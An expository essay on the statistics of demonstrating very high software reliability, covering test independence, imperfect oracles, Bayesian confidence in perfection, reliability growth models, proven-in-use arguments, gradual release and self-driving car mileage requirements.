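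The difference between tests and service can also be far smaller than that. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe programs that stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The maker's records of use will usually leave this mode out. If the combination turns up now and then in a new customer's plant, the program will keep failing there, even though its inputs otherwise match the records. Ladkin and Littlewood also mention a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

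Independence matters because failures may come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next with probability c. Their formula implies that, when failures are rare, n tests count as only about n(1 − c) independent ones. If c is 0.9, the tester needs about 46,000 tests to support a pfd of 10⁻³ instead of 4,600. If c is 1, the tests all pass or all fail, and a program with a pfd slightly above 10⁻⁴ will pass any number of them with a probability of almost 0.9999. This could happen if the tests were all too easy.

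Littlewood and Wright consider it a reasonable idealisation to treat demands on a reactor protection system as independent, because real demands are far apart and the system probably retains nothing from the previous one. A flight computer's successive inputs, however, are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so counting each as an independent test would greatly overstate the evidence. It is safer to count whole flights.

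The third condition fails for a program with a slowly filling counter, unless each test runs from one restart to the next. The fourth rules out even small changes. Daniels and Tudor note that the result holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that testing must start again for a new release unless somebody can justify reusing the old evidence. An operator who updates a program every year could never complete a five-year test of any one version. New releases can also bring new faults, as happened with the update that left an Airbus flight-control computer vulnerable to cosmic particles.

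The oracle checks whether the program behaved correctly in each test. This is fairly easy for a reactor, because every simulated incident should end with the reactor shutting down. For a flight-control program, the oracle must check a stream of commands many times a second, which usually requires another program. In Ashmore's tests, the oracle took up nearly all the time. Without it, each core could run about a million tests a second instead of 320.

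Suppose an oracle detects only half of all failures, at random. A program with a pfd of 10⁻³ then appears to fail once in 2,000 demands, so the tester needs 9,200 clean results to reach 99 percent confidence, instead of the 4,600 needed with a perfect oracle. If the oracle misses nine failures in ten, the tester needs 46,000. A tester who knows the miss rate can compensate by running more tests.

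More tests do not help if the oracle cannot detect the failures that matter, for instance because the people who wrote it misunderstood the requirements in the same way as the programmers. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that imperfect detection does not necessarily prevent testers from bounding very low failure probabilities, but can limit their confidence in the bound. If there is a 2 percent chance that the oracle cannot recognise any of the program's failures, a program with a pfd of 10⁻³ will pass 4,603 tests about 3 percent of the time rather than 1 percent, which leaves the tester with 97 percent confidence. More tests could raise this to 98 percent, but no higher.

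## How much prior belief can add to test results

Besides test results, the assessors of a flight-control program know who wrote it, how the team checked it and how the team's earlier programs performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rates the program might have, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

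Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that a short test can leave an assessor confident of a very low failure rate only if the assessor was already nearly that confident before the test.

### The chance of surviving longer

Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The density at failure rate λ is

bᵃ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a),

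where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Roughly speaking, someone with this prior believes what they would believe after watching the program fail a times in b hours. If the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, b grows to b + t₀ and a stays the same. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of surviving a further t hours, over the posterior gives

R = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

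For an assessor who starts out ignorant, Littlewood and Strigini use a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. This amounts to setting a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula becomes

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an assessor starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability, then after any failure-free run, the program has an even chance of running as long again without failing. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this assumption of ignorance is rather unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor who has prior beliefs about the program's reliability.

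Suppose a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning an even chance of lasting that long, and testers can run it for only 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini ask which gamma priors would let an assessor conclude that the program meets this requirement after a test with no failures. Before any testing, an assessor whose prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 gives the program a 45.8 percent chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises this to 50 percent. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance starts at 49.9 percent. In both cases the test adds very little to what the assessor already believed.

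Whatever the shape of the prior, the chance that a program will last another million hours after lasting 1,000 is the prior chance of lasting 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of lasting 1,000. The first assessor was already 92 percent sure that the program would pass the 1,000-hour test, so passing it can multiply the chance of a long life by only 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Passing a test can raise confidence a lot only if the assessor thought the program might well fail.

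An exception is someone who gives the program a 50 percent chance of failing within 1,000 hours but a 25 percent chance of lasting a million. This person will also reach 50 percent after the test. They think the program is probably either poor or superb, which is an odd belief about failure rates in general but a natural one for someone who thinks the program either contains a serious fault or does not.

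### The probability of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, make this belief explicit. They define the probability of perfection, P, as the probability that a program contains no fault that could cause the failures in question. These may be only the dangerous failures, and the program must be right about what its users actually need, not just about its written specification. A program survives T uses if it is perfect, or if it is faulty but the faults do not show, so

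chance of surviving T uses = P + (1 − P) × (chance that a faulty program survives T uses).

This is never less than P, however large T is. A small failure probability guarantees no such minimum, because enough use will produce a failure. For three of Bertolino and Strigini's examples, the table gives the failure probability per use that would leave a 90 percent chance of no failure.

| System | Uses over its whole life | Failure probability per use needed |
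|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years, 2 demands a year | 60 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Airliner type, 400 aircraft, 30 years | 3.6 million flights | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Car model, 1 million cars, 10 years | 3 billion trips | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Testing can support the first figure but not the third. But an assessor who is 90 percent confident that the program is perfect can claim at least a 90 percent chance of no failure in each of the three cases. This claim also avoids one of the main weaknesses of statistical testing, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. As Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, it therefore remains valid in any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses.

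The goal of reviews and proofs is also perfection. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the people who build or approve life-critical software see an extra verification step as raising the chance that no dangerous defect is left, rather than as lowering an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, a proof that a program can never deadlock supports the claim that it has no fault of that kind. If the proof is wrong, it tells the assessor nothing about how often the program would deadlock.

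A probability of perfection is not enough by itself. Someone can be 99 percent sure that a program is perfect without knowing how it will behave if it is not, and it may behave very badly. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples from software built for very high reliability. The Space Shuttle's first delivered software had a bug that disrupted more than 1 in 100 start-ups, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission but that a single realistic test would have exposed. Even a modest amount of testing therefore adds evidence about how an imperfect program would behave, which makes it worth combining with confidence in perfection.

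### Reasoning from the worst prior

To combine prior belief with test results using Bayes' theorem, an assessor needs a complete prior, including a view of how often the program would fail if it were faulty. Few people can supply one. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right. An expert on critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns how often a very reliable one would fail.

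In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and the assessor calculates the result for the least favourable one.

The simplest case comes before any testing. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a program's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and will say nothing more. The worst prior that fits this statement puts 99 percent of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the remaining 1 percent at a pfd of 1, a program that always fails. If y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt about it, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

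x + y − xy,

which is about 0.01 here. The doubt matters a thousand times more than the claim. Bishop and colleagues had seen people argue that high confidence in 10⁻⁵ makes it safe to treat 10⁻³ as certain, but in this example the worst case is ten times higher than 10⁻³.

One successful test rules out a program that always fails, so the worst prior changes once testing begins. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found the worst prior for an assessor who gives a probability to each of several ranges of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the tests produce no failures, this prior concentrates the probability as close to a critical pfd as the stated ranges allow. A program with this pfd has a fair chance of passing the tests but also a fair chance of failing later.

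An assessor who thinks every probability of failure on demand (pfd) equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99 percent sure that the program will handle the next 46 correctly. Salako and Muhammad considered a more cautious assessor, who accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. This assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many, for the same confidence.

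### An example with 90 percent confidence in perfection

Suppose that an assessor is 90 percent confident that a program is perfect and assumes nothing about how likely it is to fail if it isn't. The program has handled k independent demands without failing. What is the lowest chance that it will handle k more?

Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts the whole 10 percent on a single pfd, q. Let z = (1 − q)ᵏ, the chance that the faulty version passes k demands. It passes 2k demands with probability z², so the chance of surviving the second k, given the first, is

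R = (0.9 + 0.1z²) / (0.9 + 0.1z).

The next table gives R for several faulty versions, taking k as 1,000.

| pfd of the faulty version | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests (z) | Chance of surviving 1,000 more (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.10 | 99.0% |
| 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 | 97.4% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 99.1% |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 99.9% |

If the faulty version is very unreliable, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it is very reliable, it will probably survive the next 1,000 demands anyway. The worst case therefore lies in between. To find it exactly, set the derivative of R with respect to z to zero, which gives

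z² + 18z − 9 = 0,

so z = √90 − 9, or about 0.487. At this point R equals 2z, or 97.4 percent. The value of k has dropped out, so the answer is the same for a hundred demands or a million.

The same method works when the future period is longer or shorter than the test. If it is r times as long, the minimum is (1 + r)zʳ, with z again chosen to make R as low as possible.

| Future period compared with the test | Lowest chance of survival, 90% confidence in perfection | Chance of survival, ignorance prior |
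|---|---|---|
| One hundredth as long | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| One tenth as long | 99.6% | 90.9% |
| Equally long | 97.4% | 50.0% |
| Ten times as long | 92.7% | 9.1% |
| A hundred times as long | 90.5% | 1.0% |

For long periods of future operation, the result falls towards the 90 percent that the assessor started with. The tests provide little evidence about so distant a future, but the assessor's belief in perfection keeps the result from falling lower.

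Prior belief can add a great deal to test results, but 10⁻⁹ remains hard to demonstrate. Strigini and Povyakalo note that the method extends to failure rates, with hours in place of demands. In the worst case, the chance of failure in the next hour after k failure-free hours is then about 0.039/k. Getting this below 10⁻⁹ takes about 39 million hours of testing, which is 25 times less than the ignorance prior requires but still about 4,500 years on one machine. Ten machines accumulate about 88,000 hours in a year. To claim 10⁻⁹ after that much testing, an assessor would have to start out about 99.98 percent confident that the program was perfect.

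Prior belief can add more when the target is for a fleet to avoid a particular failure throughout its service life. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets 10⁻⁹ per hour for one failure condition has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding that failure for 30 years. If we are 90 percent confident that a second fleet's software is perfect, that fleet has the same chance with no testing. But in the other 10 percent of cases, the first fleet would probably have one accident, whereas the second fleet's software might fail on every hundredth flight. Strigini and Povyakalo think that regulators and the public would also want evidence against such frequent failures, though it could be much weaker than a demonstration of 10⁻⁹.

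A single failure invalidates the argument because it shows that the program is not perfect. Since the assessor has stated no beliefs about faulty programs, the lowest possible chance of survival then drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage because it matches how people respond when a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, which is to withdraw it and look for the cause. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can avoid the drop to zero by also stating how reliable the program is likely to be if it is faulty, but each additional belief needs evidence.

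### Where the 90 percent could come from

An assessor who claims a prior belief of 90 percent needs a reason for it, and Ladkin (2005) doubted that anyone could have one. He argued that before testing, a developer cannot be confident of less than one failure in a million hours, because even the best practice leaves about one fault in every few thousand lines of code.

This seems right for large programs, but the same figure gives some hope for tiny ones. Suppose careful work leaves one fault per 3,000 lines, and faults occur independently. A 300-line program then has about a 90 percent chance of containing no faults, while a 30,000-line program has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Bertolino and Strigini reach a similar view without the arithmetic. They find a more than 90 percent chance of perfection plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, if people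 have checked it very thoroughly. They also find it plausible when the claim covers only a few specific failures and a proof or other rigorous check rules those out. In other cases, they say, even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to justify.

An average over other people's programs is weak evidence about a particular one. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of "probability of perfection". One is the share of perfect programs in some population, such as all those that a company has produced by the same method. The other is an assessor's confidence that one particular program, which either is perfect or is not, is perfect. The assessor has to show that the new program belongs to the population before basing this confidence on the share.

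Even then, the record would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who began in ignorance should expect it to succeed next time with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

A 90 percent probability that the next program is perfect requires eight perfect predecessors, and 99 percent requires 98. But nobody can be certain that the predecessors were perfect, only that they ran for a long time without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing "perfect" with a probability of failure on demand extremely close to zero, which Zhao calls quasi-perfection. The calculation hardly changes if that probability is small enough, but the assessor still needs the predecessors' records, and in 1998 Bertolino and Strigini found that people were not collecting them.

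Rushby (2014) proposed testing the idea by experiment. He thought it was hard to judge standards for critical software by how many faults or failures they prevent, because the software is supposed to be so good that neither will turn up. He therefore wanted to test a larger theory, in which following a standard gives confidence that a program has no faults, and this confidence supports a cautious prediction of failure-free operation. Until somebody does this kind of work, a figure of 90 percent is mostly expert judgement, and two competent experts could reasonably give very different figures.

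### When all the tests might be easy

The example assumed that each test was independent of the others. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor is only nearly sure of this. They imagined three assessors trying to show that a pfd was below 10⁻⁴, each with a 5 percent suspicion that successes come in clusters. At first, the assessors' confidence rose with each failure-free test, almost as if they had no suspicion. Then it levelled off and began to fall, and with enough failure-free tests it would have fallen to zero.

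As the record of passed tests grows, a cautious assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the tests are all too easy. If they are, even a program that misses the reliability target will pass a million of them as readily as ten, whereas a very good but imperfect program will eventually fail if the tests are independent. A longer perfect record therefore fits the first explanation better than the second, even though every test result was good news.

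The possibility of perfection prevents this collapse, because a perfect program also passes any number of tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that confidence then rises towards a ceiling of

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ),

where θ is the prior confidence in perfection, b is the pfd limit that the assessor wants to support, and φ is the suspicion of clustering. With θ at 90 percent and φ at 5 percent, the ceiling is 94.7 percent. With φ at 1 percent, it is 98.9 percent. More tests cannot raise it. The assessor has to find other evidence that the tests were hard enough and that the oracle works.

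If the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the program is perfect, a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99 percent confident that the pfd is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a 0.35 percent doubt about independence, that limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. These are worst cases, and an assessor with good reasons to trust the tests can rule many of them out. Still, few assessors could honestly put their doubts about a test programme below 0.35 percent.

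Oddly, a few failures can help an assessor who makes no claim of perfection. An isolated failure among many successes shows that the tests do not all pass or fail together, so confidence can again rise towards certainty, although this takes many more tests.

### Whether to give design faults probabilities at all

Bishop and colleagues recall that around 1980, some software experts were hard to persuade that failures were uncertain at all. They say most have since accepted that even an unchanging program can have a failure probability. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether to put a number on an assessor's doubt about a claim, which some engineers would rather not do.

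In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners they respected firmly opposed demanding probabilities for design faults. These critics thought nobody could produce such numbers, so asking for them wasted resources and tempted people to deceive themselves. They wanted better methods of assurance, without attaching numbers to the results.

Strigini and Povyakalo show how assessors can deceive themselves with an assumption that looks cautious. The assessor who is 90 percent confident in perfection might fill in the missing belief by treating every pfd as equally likely if the program is faulty. This seems very pessimistic, since it means that a faulty program fails half the time on average. But such programs hardly ever pass 1,000 tests, so after 1,000 successes the assessor would put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands at about 1 in 18,000. That is almost 500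 times more optimistic than the worst case, which is 1 in 38.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that refusing to use numbers does not remove the uncertainty. The critics believe that some methods of assurance are better than others, which presumably means that systems approved by those methods will have fewer accidents. That is already a claim about how likely accidents are, and people who disagree about it need some way to debate it. Littlewood and Strigini regard it as a benefit if a probabilistic argument shows only limited grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service.

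Their reply is convincing as long as the assessor has to show where the numbers came from. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability the stated beliefs will strongly influence the answer, whatever method the assessor uses. But if an assessor has to write down 99.98 percent confidence that a program is perfect, others can challenge that number, which is harder to do when the assessor only announces that the program meets 10⁻⁹ after 88,000 hours of testing.

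## Evidence from fixing faults and from long service

The calculations so far have mostly concerned a single unchanging program that has not failed. With most real programs, developers find faults, repair them and test again, and customers may then run the program for millions of hours. Both the repairs and the hours of service are evidence about reliability, and people often suggest using them to get around the limits of testing.

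### Extrapolating from repairs

A reliability growth model is a formula that engineers fit to the times between a program's failures as they repair it. If those times are getting longer, the model extends the trend to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair, without a new round of testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe these models as the most mature way to assess software, and their predictions are often accurate for modest reliability targets. No single model works for every program, but an assessor can compare how well several have predicted the same program's failures so far.

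Butler and Finelli asked whether such a model could reach ultra-high reliability. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured how often six programs failed as they removed one bug after another. In the program labelled A1, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent at the first stage to about 0.08 percent at the sixth. On a logarithmic scale these points lie roughly on a straight line, along which each repair makes failures about four times rarer. Butler and Finelli extended the line:

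1. The target was a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a 10-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, this allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.
2. The line first drops below that value at the 24th bug, so the developers must find and remove 23.
3. The 23rd bug causes a failure about once in 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs.
4. At a tenth of a second per test, finding that one bug takes about 340,000 years on average.

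For the other five programs, the last bug takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

Simply testing the finished program against the same target would take an expected 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, so the growth model reduces the time for A1 by only about a factor of three. The model can predict the effect of removing a bug, but someone has to find the bug first, and the last one causes failures only about three times as often as the target allows. The reduction is larger when each repair improves reliability more. In the program with the shortest time, each repair made failures about 37 times rarer.

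These figures also assume that the model's line, fitted to six points, holds for another eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody could check. Butler and Finelli repeated the exercise for a slow system, which receives one input a minute and can be tested a thousand times faster than it runs in service. Finding the last bug then takes 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

### Diminishing returns

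Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to failures from the testing of a command and control system. After every ten failures, they estimated the mean time to the next one. The table gives four of their results, with both times in the same units of execution time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
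| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If the program kept improving at that rate, making it ten times more reliable would take about 80 times as much testing. One program is weak evidence for that figure, but Littlewood and Strigini report that they have consistently seen diminishing returns.

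The likely reason is that testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing one of them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from Adams, who studied large IBM systems and found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with fifty such faults and no others would fail about once a century, and repairing one of them would lower its failure rate by only 2 percent.

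Most growth models also assume that every repair works, or they average out the effect of the occasional bad one. This is a serious weakness for a safety-critical program, because a bad repair can introduce a fault much worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out from failure data except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

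### A worst-case bound on what remains

Growth models extrapolate from the failures that testers have seen. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found a limit that needs only the number of faults at the start, N, and the hours of use since then, T. The average failure rate of the program is then at most

N / (eT),

where e is about 2.718.

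A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a chance e^(−λT) of staying hidden for T hours, so on average it contributes λe^(−λT) to the failure rate afterwards. This contribution is small if λ is large, because somebody has probably found and removed the fault, and also if λ is very small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is largest at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so N faults can contribute at most N/(eT) on average.

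For example, if a program starts with 30 faults and runs for 100,000 hours, its expected failure rate is at most 30 / (2.718 × 100,000), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A developer with a reasonable estimate of N, the initial number of faults, can calculate this bound before testing begins, which makes it useful for planning. But reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour could take 11 billion hours with 30 faults, and 368 million hours even with one.

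Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, list the assumptions behind the bound:

- Each fault keeps the same failure rate, which requires a stable operational profile.
- Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others.
- No two faults cause failures on the same inputs, so their rates add up.
- Users notice every failure, and developers correct the fault at once.

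The last assumption is easy to relax. If a fault typically causes three failures before anyone corrects it, the bound is three times higher. A repair that adds a new fault is harder to allow for, because N no longer equals the number of faults at the start.

The bound is also an average over possible outcomes, so it does not guarantee the failure rate of any one program. If a program starts with a single fault at the worst rate, there is a 37 percent chance that the fault is still there, causing failures at a rate of 1/T, and a 63 percent chance that it has been removed, leaving the program with no faults.

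For a very small program, the expected number of faults may be less than one. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that there are none, and otherwise expects one, can set N to 0.1. The bound then falls to 10⁻⁹ after about 37 million hours, close to the 39 million hours that Strigini and Povyakalo's method required for the same confidence in perfection. The results are similar because both methods are based on the fault that is most likely to pass the tests and still do harm later.

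### Proven in use

Some programs have very long service records before anyone proposes them for a critical job. IEC 61508 calls a component "proven in use" if its service record is good enough to justify using it elsewhere. Its guidance applies the failure-free bound to hours of service instead of hours of testing.

Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires nearly 500,000 failure-free hours at 99 percent confidence, as the chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes, but popular products can easily exceed that. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, more than twice the 46 million the formula requires.

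Ladkin and Littlewood think that using long service as evidence usually does not work, because a service record has to meet the same conditions as a test run. They insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use be identical to that in the old one, not just similar. All the hours of service must come from the version that the client will use, each run must begin from a defined state, and somebody must have recorded every failure, including any that another failure concealed.

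Software can violate the requirement of a defined starting state in ways few users would suspect. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts because it uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about someone who set this memory to zero to tidy it up, after which the random-number generator stopped working properly.

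Complete failure records are probably hardest to obtain for ordinary products. A customer whose machine freezes may restart it and tell nobody. Unreported failures weaken the record just as an oracle that misses failures weakens a test.

The best-known example of changed inputs is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked reliably on Ariane 4. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* points out that the relevant inputs on the new rocket did not overlap with the old ones at all. The Ariane 4 flights were therefore no evidence of how the software would handle the new inputs.

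A small change in a program's inputs can cause a large change in its behaviour, so the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach firmly rejects the idea that nearly identical conditions justify nearly the same confidence. This seems too strict when someone can measure the difference between the conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo's example of a reactor that faces the same kinds of demand in new proportions produced a weaker but still useful bound. The chapter is right about inputs that the record never included, and a client often cannot tell which inputs these are.

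### What a patch does to the record

Suppose a program has run for 10 million hours without a failure. At 99 percent confidence, its failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The developer then changes a few lines. If there is a 1 percent chance that the change added a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours, this possibility alone adds 10⁻⁵ per hour (0.01 × 10⁻³) to the expected failure rate, which is more than 20 times the earlier limit.

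Another 10,000 hours without a failure would almost rule out a fault that bad. But a new fault that causes a failure once in a million hours would probably go undetected in those 10,000 hours, and ruling it out would take several million more hours without a failure. The new version therefore needs almost as long a record as the old one, unless the developer has other reasons to believe the change did no harm.

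Growth models and proven-in-use arguments treat repairs in opposite ways. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound uses all operating hours since the start, across all versions, because it assumes that repairs only remove faults, whereas a strict proven-in-use argument restarts the count at zero with each version. For a real patch, usually some but not all of the earlier hours should count, depending on how well the developer can show what the patch affects. If there is convincing evidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old hours still count, and any error is on the cautious side.

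### Gradual release

Engineers who cannot show in advance that a system is safe enough for wide use can start with a few copies and add more if nothing goes wrong. Strigini (2025) gives a simple calculation that explains why this makes sense. Suppose safety analysis puts the chance of a mishap at 10⁻⁷ per mission, but the assessor is only 90 percent sure of the analysis and thinks the chance could otherwise be 10⁻². The overall chance is then

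0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

Almost all the risk comes from doubt about the system's reliability, and early operation without a mishap is good at reducing that doubt. A system with a 10⁻² chance of a mishap per mission would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 missions without one.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast such a release can expand. They apply conservative Bayesian inference, a form of worst-case reasoning, to an assessor's initial confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Each period without a mishap then supports operating for a further period of a certain length, which they call the confidence horizon. The table gives the initial confidence an assessor needs to be 95 or 99 percent sure of no mishap in the next period.

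| Next period compared with the record so far | Initial confidence needed for 95% | Initial confidence needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth as long | 7% | 53% |
| One fifth as long | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as long | 95% | 99% |

To be confident that a system will run safely for a long further period, an assessor must begin almost as confident as they want to end up. Confidence about a shorter period can come mostly from the system's operating record. An assessor who gives the system only an even chance of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95 percent sure that it will run safely for one fifth as long as it already has.

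"As long" means the total operation of all copies together, so a growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, their total operation grows with the square of the time. A horizon of k times the past operation lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the period in which that operation was accumulated. With k at 5, a year without a mishap gives a horizon of about 17 more months instead of five years.

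Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving vehicles on a closed site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and these 120 vehicle-months of safe operation support 600 more. Five vehicles would take ten years to complete those 600. If the operator instead adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months, although it lengthens again as safe operation accumulates. Adding three a month for the first year would keep the horizon above 15 months, which gives the operator more time to notice a problem.

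Releasing a system in small steps is still risky. With 50 percent initial confidence, each step may carry up to a 5 percent chance of a mishap, and the chance of a mishap at some point could be as high as 50 percent. Gradual release does give a good chance that a seriously defective system will fail while few copies exist, which protects the public as a whole but not the people near those first copies.

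As in Strigini and Povyakalo's method, a single mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in a release, but a very large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and the method does not cover that stage. It also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Bishop and colleagues think this assumption may well hold for vehicles in a mine, whose safety functions can be simple and seldom need updating. For cars on public roads, they recommend the method only for the first stage of testing.

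### Self-driving cars

Road testing of self-driving cars is a prominent attempt to establish a system's safety by operating it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than this at 95 percent confidence takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

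Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. The last column below is calculated for cars that are truly 20 percent better and a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting this at 95 percent confidence.

| Human benchmark per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
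| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected to Kalra and Paddock's assumption of a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles, another of their figures, in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars can supply the evidence only after somebody has allowed it on the road. Airliner regulators face the same difficulty, since they cannot tell from the good record of most past types whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

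Prior confidence in the cars' safety reduces the driving required, but not enough to avoid the problem. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation in which the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if an assessor is already 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet has now driven about 275 million miles without a human driver, which is Kalra and Paddock's first figure. The company began as Google's self-driving project, whose cars had covered 1.3 million test miles by 2015. Its release has in effect been gradual, with driverless service opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the total on Waymo's safety page was 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would have passed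 275 million in early July.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

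Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Even in the most severe category, if the expected number of crashes were more than about eight, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing three or fewer, and eight is far below 58. Waymo did not need billions of miles because it takes far fewer miles to show an 80 percent improvement than a 20 percent one.

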